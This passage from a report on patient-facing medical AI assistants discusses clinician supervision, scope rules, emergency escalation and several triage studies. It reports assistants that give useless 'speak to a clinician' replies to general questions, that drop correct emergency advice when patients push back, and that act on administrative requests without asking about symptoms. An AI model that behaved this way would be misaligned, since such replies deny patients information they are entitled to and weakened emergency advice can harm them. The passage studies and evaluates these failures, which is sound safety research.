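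At the telehealth company Alan Health, a general practitioner rates every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and takes over if necessary. But a patient who reads "this is probably a pulled muscle" may go to bed before the doctor reviews the reply, and so miss any correction.

The clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues used the most intensive supervision of all. Between April and November 2025, seven internal medicine physicians took turns watching 100 urgent-care patients chat with AMIE, following each conversation through a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

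- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

They stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

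This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, as the researchers intended, so the absence of stops is not evidence either way about whether an assistant can withhold them. The study is more informative about what supervisors contribute. They made remarks to patients three times, once to clarify symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. The first two concerned emergencies even though clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. No patient needed AMIE to send them to an emergency department, so its ability to do so remains untested in the clinic.

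Screening patients beforehand was imperfect too. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat had a pregnancy-related or mental-health problem that the study excluded. Screening missed them because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. An organisation that restricts its assistant to certain complaints should expect the same.

### Evasion, delay and patients who give up

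Current models rarely refuse outright. In *HealMed* (2026), which collected 3,600 answers per model to medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time. A restricted assistant is more likely to give a polite but useless reply. If Ruth asks what angina is and the assistant tells her to speak to a clinician, it avoids a breach by withholding information she could find on any health website. A scope rule should list the general questions the assistant must answer as well as the ones it must decline.

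Checking replies also takes time. A two-second check on each reply would add 40 seconds to a 20-reply conversation, not counting any rewriting. Delay can lead developers to make other compromises. After 50 conversations in the clinic study, AMIE had become so slow that the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of performance.

The number of patients who would give up is harder to estimate. In the clinic study, 100 of the 114 who started a chat finished it, and most of the others had technical problems or departed from the study's procedure. But those patients received at least $25, already had an appointment, and were talking to an assistant that would discuss possible diagnoses. People may well be more likely to quit if the assistant keeps declining to answer. A service needs to count those who leave, because otherwise their departure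 can make its safety record look better. A patient who closes the chat after the first refusal won't receive an out-of-scope reply that the assistant might have given later.

### Making sure "call an ambulance now" gets through

The most dangerous false alarm is a checker that removes emergency advice. Because g-AMIE's definition of advice includes referrals, a checker that applied it literally would rewrite "call an ambulance now". This conflict needs an explicit order of precedence, in which the higher rule always wins:

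1. If the patient reports an emergency sign from a list that clinicians have approved, the software sends a fixed message telling them to call an ambulance. No checker may block, soften or delay it.
2. If an answer about an emergency sign is missing or unclear, the assistant asks once more and then connects the patient to a person.
3. The protocol sets the level of care. New symptoms can raise it, but only a clinician can lower it.
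4. The assistant gives no diagnosis, prognosis or advice on treatment.
5. Within these limits, the assistant answers questions, explains what happens next and comforts the patient.

Suppose Ruth writes that the pain has spread to her jaw, and asks whether she is having a heart attack and should take her tablet first. Before the model drafts anything, the software checks her message against a list of emergency signs and immediately sends the ambulance message. She can ask the ambulance service her questions. Checking first would also have helped Amy, the patient in g-AMIE's test whose vomit looked like coffee grounds, as long as the list included that sign.

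The emergency message could also say that these symptoms can mean a heart attack, which would give Ruth a good reason to call. The model would break the fourth rule if it wrote that sentence itself, but clinicians have approved the sentence and its trigger in advance.

The second rule is necessary because systems treat missing information differently. ALLMTS treats a symptom as absent if the note doesn't mention it, which would be reckless for a red flag in a live conversation. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version that can ask about missing symptoms or pass the case to a nurse. The mental-health checker instead treats an unclear crisis signal as a crisis, which contributes to its many false alarms. The flowchart system stays on the same question until it gets a clear answer. This is the best starting point, but it needs a limit because someone having a heart attack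 may stop typing.

The third rule should prevent assistants from backing down from emergency advice, as Mittal and colleagues saw them do. But patients who typed the wrong answer will have to explain the mistake to a person.

The emergency list has to stay fairly short, because an exception that applied to any vague sign of danger could send a large share of patients to hospital. In the ALLMTS experiment, the model without its guidelines recommended too urgent a level of care in 44% of cases.

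### Monitoring after release

An assistant that passes its tests can still fail with real patients, so someone has to read real conversations. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions of a voice assistant for older adults and found drift in 10.5% of its replies but 36% of its sessions. Drift was usually rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In physical wellness sessions, it rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth of the session to 38% in the seventh. A reviewer who skimmed only the openings would have missed most of it. *All Required, In Order* (2026) similarly argues that success on individual turns rarely means that the whole encounter complied with the rules.

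Reviewers should read some complete conversations chosen at random and others chosen because they look risky. Suppose 1% of a service's 10,000 monthly conversations contain a breach, and half of these are among the 500 longest. Reading 100 of those 500 would uncover about ten breaches, while reading 100 random conversations would uncover about one. Reading the long conversations is better for finding problems to fix, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common breaches are.

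Developers also need to repeat their tests after every change, however small it seems. Lyu and colleagues ran the same 500 exchanges through their checker before and after a revision, and the share it blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. Most of the increase came from rewording the questions the model answered. The clinicians' new rules had almost no effect when the researchers applied them to the facts the model had extracted earlier.

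A change of model can have a much larger effect. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced unsafe content for 1.6% of them, while two medically adapted relatives did so for 4.8% and 61.2%. A buyer couldn't have guessed which adaptation was safer from the word "medical" in its name. Testing each update on a fixed set of conversations, scored with a rubric such as the one in *PatientAgentBench*, would reveal such a change in safety before patients encountered it. The set should include emergencies and harmless questions, so that an update can't pass by refusing everything.

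Finally, the service should log what triggered each hand-over, what the assistant told the patient, when a clinician opened the case and what the clinician decided. The opening time matters because a summary can go unread. In the clinic study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Those patients had a visit booked anyway, but for someone in Ruth's position on a Sunday evening, an unread summary could mean that nobody knows she needs help. The log can't reveal cases that the assistant should have passed on but didn't, which is another reason to read a random sample of conversations.

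### People who have no clinician to ask

All these safeguards assume that someone is available to take over, and critics can fairly object that many people have nobody. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care physicians in virtually every country. In their study, AMIE's suggestions usually included the right diagnosis. For a person several hours from a clinic, "a clinician will answer that" may be untrue. Withholding the answer also doesn't stop people from treating themselves. Jamil and Schmitt cite a review of studies in 52 countries that estimated pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 63.4% of the encounters assessed. Refusals may also be uneven across languages. In the *HealMed* test, GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.44% overall.

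The evidence for unrestricted advice, though, comes from well-supported patients. AMIE's patients had a physician watching and an appointment within five days, so someone could correct a wrong suggestion. People without a clinician, who have the most to gain from a correct diagnosis, are also the least protected from a wrong one. Jamil and Schmitt also cite an American survey in which 14% of recent users of health AI reported skipping a visit to a provider. This suggests that some people use AI instead of care they could have obtained, though it doesn't show that the advice caused them to skip the visit.

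A service with no clinicians should therefore have a different scope from one designed for a staffed clinic. It could explain illnesses in general terms, teach people the signs of an emergency and give self-care advice from a protocol that local clinicians have approved. It could also support whatever health workers are available. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot in India, answers questions from community health workers who have only a few weeks of training, and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. A ban on individualized advice is meant to leave that advice to a professional. If no clinician will ever read the case, the ban still protects patients from some bad answers, but it also leaves them with no individualized advice.

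## How well do AI tools choose the level of care?

An assistant that declines to name a disease can still tell a user to wait until Monday to seek care. If its scope includes triage, its advice on where and how soon to seek care probably matters most for the user's safety. The best-known figure on how well an AI product gives this advice comes from a January 2026 test by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. They tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch and found that it recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. Their arithmetic is right, but the figure rests on two medical conditions, and other researchers have since got very different results from the same cases by changing how a model had to answer.

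### How Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

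ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers from published guidelines and agreed closely. For half the vignettes, called edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had one correct answer each.

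| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's table shows that ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The abstract instead gives the shares it got right, 35% and 48%, but these look like failure rates because they follow the phrase "the most dangerous failures".

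The over-triage is less alarming than it sounds. The four non-urgent scenarios were a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health chose too high a level of care in 95% of responses when given only symptoms, but in 34% when also given measurements or test results. Many cautious nurses would also tell a caller with unexplained bleeding to see a doctor.

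The emergencies came from just two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 5 of 32 responses. In all 33 errors, it chose C instead of D.

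ChatGPT Health often identified the danger in its written explanations. In the asthma case, it repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the diabetes case, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

In the journal's published reviews, one reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were too few to support the main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or about one in six. Neither figure is the product's true miss rate, which depends on how many emergencies are obvious and how many develop gradually. The same reviewer pointed out that changing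 a patient's race or gender barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

### Family remarks, crisis banners and stated confidence

News coverage also reported the effect of remarks from friends or family who played down the symptoms. In edge cases, ChatGPT Health moved away from its usual recommendation in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and dividing the odds with a remark by the odds without one gives about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

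The effect is real but easy to exaggerate. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 96% of all edge-case responses stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls the product "easily persuaded by friends and family". The patients in this test also sent only one message, so unlike Joy and Farhan's patients, they never argued with the answer.

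More worryingly, the banner that links users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one high-risk patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal test results. The triage recommendations were the same in both versions, so a service that audited only those recommendations would have missed this failure.

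Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked ChatGPT Health how confident it was. Its stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for vignette difficulty. A developer who handed over only the cases where the model reported low confidence would catch few of its mistakes.

### OpenAI's objection

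An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the Mount Sinai study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Digital Health Insights, the company said more specifically that it built the tool for conversations in which users add details in reply to follow-up questions. The study's prompt ruled out such questions because it required the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask something first.

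Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that their vignettes were complete, organised and unambiguous. They argue that if the product misses emergencies in these vignettes, its performance with incomplete messages from real consumers "is unlikely to be superior". Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use the tool for triage whatever OpenAI intends, so somebody should find out where it fails.

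The second argument is strong, but the first only partly answers OpenAI. A patient who describes symptoms vaguely but is asked good follow-up questions could get better advice than one who describes them precisely to an assistant that may not ask any. Ramaswamy and colleagues' data also suggest that fuller information doesn't always make triage safer. ChatGPT Health sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in only 11 of 16 when it also had the laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that reassuring normal values may have misled it.

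A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels of care. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it was easier to reproduce, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording of the prompt. Their study therefore couldn't show how much the format affected the results.

### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the remarks or obstacles, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All six were newer than GPT-5-mini, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded as the model behind ChatGPT Health. A physician checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words and had eight replaced because the rewriting had changed the content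 or urgency.

| How the patient wrote | How the model answered | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed between the first row and the third, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled. ChatGPT Health got 80.0% of the same 60 vignettes right, close to the newer models' 81.8%. It under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version, or 25%. The newer models' under-triage rate of 17% is therefore more fairly compared with 25% than with 52%, though four vignettes are a very weak basis for any percentage.

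The free-text result is weaker confirmation of the original finding than it first appears. Every reply that counted as under-triage received a C, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that these replies told the patient to get care the same day. For the symptom-only diabetes case, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that sorted the replies into the four levels were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, and they often scored this advice as a C.

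The four-level scale has no good place for an answer such as "be seen today", which is less urgent than "go to the ER now" but more urgent than "within 24–48 hours". When the same message included a request for a single letter, all 12 responses about the diabetes case were D.

An earlier experiment by the same team moved the score in the opposite direction. The team wrote its own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times without. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while two Claude models got every run right in both formats.

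In both experiments, the score changed when graded advice had to be converted to one of four letters, each standing for a level of care. In the earlier experiment, three models recommended emergency care in their own words but chose too low a letter. In the later one, the models chose the right letter more often, while the judges assigned a low letter to their written advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a fresh response, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

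### What survives of the original finding

The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies doesn't hold up, though the finding that it fails on asthma partly does. Given only symptoms, the newer models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, and no format raised the share above a third. ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. It is debatable whether the other responses were errors. The physician who audited the replies, a co-author, thought the emergency department was not the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. One doctor's opinion can't overturn a guideline, but it shows how much the headline claim depended on a debatable label.

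The answer format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's responses to the asthma version with measurements. The measurements included low oxygen and a raised carbon dioxide level, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as signs that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses, whereas the newer models, which had to use the same format, chose D in all 12 runs with the original prompt. The replication didn't test the missing crisis banners, so it doesn't cast doubt on that finding.

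Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, and did not let patients reply. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Whether that advice is safe depends on whether the patient can supply the missing information. Someone with diabetes and a meter can check their blood sugar within a minute, but someone like Ruth, told to call an ambulance "if the pain becomes severe", has to decide alone what counts as severe.

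### Verily's test with a simulated conversation

An assistant that interviews patients should be tested in conversations where it can ask questions. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the Personal Health Assistant, which Verily built on GPT-5.4-mini. They generated 800 invented patients from a published book of telephone triage protocols for nurses, then removed duplicates and two minors, leaving 772. A simulator played each patient and revealed details only when the assistant asked for them.

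Three to five physicians judged each case from the patient's details and the transcript, without seeing the assistant's recommendation. The most common answer became the reference standard, and ties generally went to the more urgent level. The table leaves out two cases that the physicians couldn't classify.

| Physicians' judgement | Assistant: immediate care | Assistant: non-urgent appointment | Assistant: self-care |
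|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (406) | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Non-urgent (305) | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care (59) | 0 | 23 | 36 |

The assistant under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent cases, and over-triaged 11.0% of non-urgent cases. Verily had set limits for these rates beforehand of 5%, 15% and 30% respectively, and the whole 95% confidence interval for each rate had to lie below its limit. The assistant met the limit for over-triage but not for either kind of under-triage. It under-triaged 28 of the 406 urgent cases, when the most it could have under-triaged and still met the limit was 11.

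Most of these misses were in cases that divided the physicians. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases (1%) that all the physicians agreed were urgent, and 25 of the other 94 urgent cases (27%). The average of 6.9% describes neither group well. An assistant could avoid many of these errors by handing over cases near the boundary, if it can recognise them. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores were uninformative, which suggests that asking the model how sure it is won't be enough.

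The table's self-care column is the most troubling for anyone who wants an assistant to send patients home. The physicians thought the patient needed a clinician in 57 of the 93 cases where the assistant recommended self-care. That proportion would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Verily deliberately included few patients who could look after themselves. The physicians also struggled with this decision, agreeing unanimously in only 5 of the 59 self-care cases, compared with 312 of the 406 urgent ones.

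Verily funded the study, and everyone who wrote it was an employee with shares in the company. Those ties would be a serious reason to doubt a favorable result, but this result is more believable because Verily reported that its own product failed to meet limits the company had set in advance. The test may still overstate how well the assistant would perform in practice. The assistant received a full medical history for every patient, including a recent visit to a doctor, and many real users would have no such record.

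### Booking first and asking later

Amazon's *PatientAgentBench* tests whether an assistant that can book appointments and order refills checks how ill the patient is before acting. Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios, with a simulated patient and 15 tools for managing appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and patient details. Two language models scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities. An average of 3 or more counted as a pass.

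The models differed more on triage than on any other quality. The pass rate was 88% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for Claude Sonnet 5, 82% for GPT-5.4, 76% for GPT-5.5, and only 32% for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% on clinical safety but only 36% on triage, where the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60%. Since GPT-5.5 also did worse than GPT-5.4, a buyer can't assume that a newer or larger model will be better at triage.

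Nearly all the models recognised obvious emergencies. They failed mostly by doing what the patient asked without first asking about symptoms, especially when the request sounded administrative. When a patient with worsening symptoms and a record of suicidal thoughts asked for a different pharmacy, many models simply made the change. If Ruth asked for "any appointment next week", a model like this could book one without learning that her chest tightens when she climbs stairs. Patients who were sceptical, stoic or brief got worse triage than talkative ones because they volunteered less. The weakest models also sometimes abandoned a correct escalation when the patient pushed back.

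The triage score behind these pass rates combines the questions the model asked, its reading of the symptoms and the level of care it recommended. When a conversation offered little to triage, the judges gave a 4 by default, which counted as a pass. The pass rates are therefore not accuracy rates. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the models that finished first and second overall. Amazon hid the models' names from the judges and compared their scores with clinicians' scores on a sample of 75 conversations. On average, the clinicians scored triage about half a point higher. This suggests the judges were not lenient in general, but it doesn't rule out that they favored answers written in their own style.

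The benchmark's rule on diagnosis is looser than g-AMIE's. It separates educational information, clinical judgement fitted to one patient, and definitive diagnosis, and reserves the last for licensed clinicians. The models' instructions let them discuss likely causes. The triage score rewards them for connecting symptoms to possible conditions, as long as they don't present one as certain. An assistant that told Ruth when to be seen but refused to mention her heart could therefore lose marks for keeping to its scope. The main results include the diagnosis rule in the clinical safety score, so a buyer can't use them to see how often a model broke that rule.

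Like Verily's, this study comes from a developer, and Amazon sells its own health assistant. The researchers used the results to add clinical screening to an assistant's instructions, which raised pass rates to nearly 99% on all six qualities without changing the model. That is encouraging, but they designed the improvement after seeing the failures on the benchmark, so a new set of scenarios would better test whether it works in general.

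Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models in any of these tests. Developers have since released more capable models, so the figures are for products from early and mid-2026 and may understate what the best models can do in December.

### When people do the asking

Simulated patients answer the question they are asked, but real people often don't know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in a set of ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group without an assigned chatbot.

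The chatbots didn't help. Bean and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' answers were inaccurate and inconsistent, and that people would do better with online searches or their own judgement. Theirs is the only one of these studies to test what people decide after talking to a model, and that decision determines whether they reach a hospital. Models that do well in medical exams can still fail to help if the user leaves out the decisive symptom or misunderstands the reply.

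All three models date from 2024. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI has said that an earlier study, apparently this one, used an old version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. Better models would probably give better answers, but Thomas Schenk, a physician and chief medical officer at the health care company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that models also have to account for users who don't know enough to describe their problem well. More medical knowledge won't fix this without better questions to the user.

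A restricted assistant may have an advantage because it leads the interview, whereas the user of a general chatbot usually decides what to mention. Patwardhan and colleagues cite the SymptomAI study, in which actively questioning ordinary users led to more accurate lists of possible conditions than letting them guide the conversation. Nobody has shown that active questioning also improves the choice of level of care. Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out scenarios, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more vividly or play it down.

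### Why these figures can't go beside the nurses'

By the physicians' judgement, Verily's assistant had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%. The English nurses whom Sexton and colleagues followed had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 87%. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from these figures that the assistant was nearly twice as good as the nurses at spotting urgent cases.

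The nurses' score depended on whether callers later went to an emergency department, while the score for Verily's assistant depended on whether it agreed with physicians who had read the same transcript. If the assistant failed to ask about a symptom, the physicians might not have known about it either, and both could agree on a wrong answer that an outcome recorded in a hospital would reveal.

Triage systems also differ in what they mean by "urgent". One scenario in the Mount Sinai test was a patient with new chest pain on exertion, much like Ruth, and the physicians decided that the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The published counts by specialty imply that ChatGPT Health gave that answer in 30 of 32 responses. Under the Dutch protocol, a patient with Ruth's symptoms could receive a U2 rating and an appointment within the hour. The Mount Sinai scale has no such level.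 Its closest option is going to the emergency department immediately, which would count as over-triage.

Differences between the cases matter just as much. Urgent cases made up 53% of Verily's set, and the protocols used to write the cases describe fairly typical illness. Real callers ring about other people, forget their medicines, and mention the important symptom last. Even in the Dutch study with simulated patients, which is the closest human comparison, staff had to ask for every fact by telephone, while ChatGPT Health received all the facts in one clear message.

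A fair comparison would give nurses and an assistant the same callers, let both ask their own questions, and judge both by the same later outcome. None of these studies did that. Verily's study came closest by having physicians assess the same cases as the assistant, but the physicians read interviews the assistant had already conducted, so the study doesn't show what they would have asked.

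## How should under- and over-escalation be measured?

To compare an assistant with a nurse, evaluators first have to agree on what each caller needed and how to count mistakes. An assistant *under-escalates* when it fails to pass on a case that needed a clinician or an emergency service, and *over-escalates* when it passes on a case that did not. Wrong triage can cause either error, but an assistant can also under-escalate by choosing the right level of care and then failing to get the case to the clinician.

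### Choosing the reference standard

An evaluator can base the correct level of urgency on an expert panel's judgment, a nurse's face-to-face triage, later hospital use or the final diagnosis. These standards can give different results for the same case. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that a clinician should see her within the hour. At the emergency department she is comfortable and her heart tracing is normal, and she goes home the same night. Two weeks later a cardiologist diagnoses stable angina.

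| Reference standard | Result for Ruth | Was "within the hour" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | New chest pain on exertion needs prompt assessment | Yes |
| Face-to-face triage | Standard care | No, too urgent |
| Emergency department attendance within 24 hours | Attended | Yes |
| Hospital admission within 24 hours | Not admitted | No, too urgent |
| Final diagnosis | Stable angina | Depends on whether the study counts it as urgent |

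The choice of outcome measure matters just as much across thousands of calls. When Sexton and colleagues judged the English nurses' urgent codes by hospital admission instead of emergency department attendance, the share counted as correct fell from 46.0% to 18.0%. Measuring only attendance would also misclassify some very ill people. Hospitals admitted 1,976 patients without an emergency department visit, and these patients would be grouped with the callers who stayed at home.

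As with the English nurses' figures, attendance also partly reflects the advice itself. For example, a service could use coin tosses to tell 500 of 1,000 callers to go to an emergency department and the other 500 to stay at home. If 300 of the first group and 50 of the second go, the coin tosses have a sensitivity of 86% (300 of 350) and a specificity of 69% (450 of 650), measured against attendance. Coin tosses can't detect illness, so their apparent accuracy comes entirely from callers following the advice.

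Admission is somewhat better because a hospital doctor decides it, but a patient who follows bad advice to stay at home may never see that doctor. Advice alone is less likely to cause deaths or urgent treatments, but these are rare and the data take longer to collect. Longer follow-up also picks up new illnesses that nobody could have detected during the call.

Face-to-face triage adds an examination, but it happens later, when the patient may have improved or got worse. Sexton and colleagues also warn that emergency departments don't assess urgency in a standardised way.

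An expert panel can judge any case, including an invented one, so it is the practical choice before release. The panel should see every fact of the case, including symptoms the assistant never asked about, and should decide before seeing the assistant's advice. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) recommends two panels of physicians that rate the cases separately and then discuss them until they agree. This produces one answer per case but can hide how much the physicians disagreed, so the evaluator should also publish the original ratings.

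The rule for breaking ties also affects the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues settled ties in favour of the less urgent level instead of the more urgent one, under-triage by Verily's assistant fell from 6.9% to 5.6% of urgent cases, and over-triage rose from 11.0% to 13.8%. The assistant failed both of its under-triage limits under either rule, which makes that conclusion more convincing.

The reference standard is sometimes doubtful. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to reconsider 15 contested answers from their replication of the ChatGPT Health test, and the physician's own choice of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. These cases were deliberately difficult, but some of what such a test counts as model error is disagreement between doctors.

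The most sensible approach is to use a panel before release and then link a sample of real conversations to hospital and death records. If the two standards give very different results, the evaluator should publish both.

### Showing the size and direction of errors

Once every case has a reference level, the evaluator can compare it with the level the assistant chose. The table shows invented results for 1,000 contacts.

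| Level needed | Emergency care now | Same day | Routine appointment | Self-care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Same day | 30 | 130 | 15 | 5 | 180 |
| Routine appointment | 5 | 90 | 280 | 25 | 400 |
| Self-care | 1 | 20 | 120 | 259 | 400 |

The assistant chose the right level for 686 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 68.6%. It chose too high a level for 266 people and too low a level for 48. Of those 48 errors, 42 were by one level, five by two levels and one by three. Telling one person with an emergency to use self-care is a far more serious error than giving 120 people a routine appointment they didn't need, but each of these 121 errors lowers accuracy by the same amount.

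Each error rate also needs its denominator, since under-triage here affected 4.8% of all contacts but 15% of emergencies.

Counting errors without measuring their size can understate a problem. Among the roughly 3,000 English callers whom emergency departments judged to need resuscitation or very urgent care, health advisors had given seven the lowest code, for self-care or no urgency, and nurses had given it to 202. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nurses, because the data leave out nearly all callers to whom health advisors gave a self-care code. The code also covers advice to contact a different service. Still, an evaluator would want to investigate those 202 calls before calls whose codes missed the threshold by a few hours.

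More detailed scales are harder to use consistently. In the Danish study *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, by Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, physicians rated calls from 1 (worst under-triage) to 7 (worst over-triage), with 4 as the best decision. Raters had disagreed on the full scale in an earlier check, but they agreed well enough on whether a call belonged in the two lowest or two highest categories, so the researchers counted only those as clinically relevant errors. An evaluator can publish both the detailed table and the simpler counts, but should base a pass or fail on categories that raters can apply reliably.

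### Weighted agreement and acceptable ranges

*Weighted kappa* condenses a table like this into one number that penalises large errors more than small ones. Each case gets a penalty, such as 0 for the right level, 1 for an error of one level and 2 for an error of two. If *O* is the total penalty, and *E* is the total expected by chance from how often the panel and the assistant used each level, then:

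weighted kappa = 1 − *O* / *E*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 770 cases that Verily's panel could classify, the published counts give a kappa of 0.72 if every error has the same penalty, 0.76 if errors of one and two levels have penalties of 1 and 2, and 0.81 if the two-level penalty rises to 4. The assistant's advice is identical in all three calculations, so a kappa is hard to interpret without its weights.

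Standard weights also ignore the direction of an error. Verily's assistant chose too low a level in 84 cases (under-triage) and too high a level in 40 (over-triage). Swapping the table's rows and columns would reverse these counts but leave all three kappas unchanged. An evaluator could penalize under-triage more heavily, but would then have to justify the heavier penalties. Weighted kappa is useful for describing how well two physicians agree, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an assistant is safe.

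Another approach is to accept a range of answers where physicians reasonably disagree. Under-triage then means choosing a level of urgency below the range, and over-triage means choosing one above it. This is fairer than requiring a single answer to a doubtful case, but a wide range can hide a dangerous tendency to choose the least urgent option. If the range runs from "emergency department now" to "within 48 hours", an assistant that always picks the later option gets full marks. The evaluation results should therefore include how often the assistant chose the least urgent answer in the range.

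The number of levels also matters. Kopka and Feufel suggest using three (emergency, non-emergency and self-care) to make studies easier to compare, and counting same-day care as non-emergency. They also advise repeating the analysis with same-day care counted as an emergency or as its own level. This check is essential for chest pain, and the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, where "be seen today" had no level of its own, illustrates the need for it.

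### Error limits from trauma care

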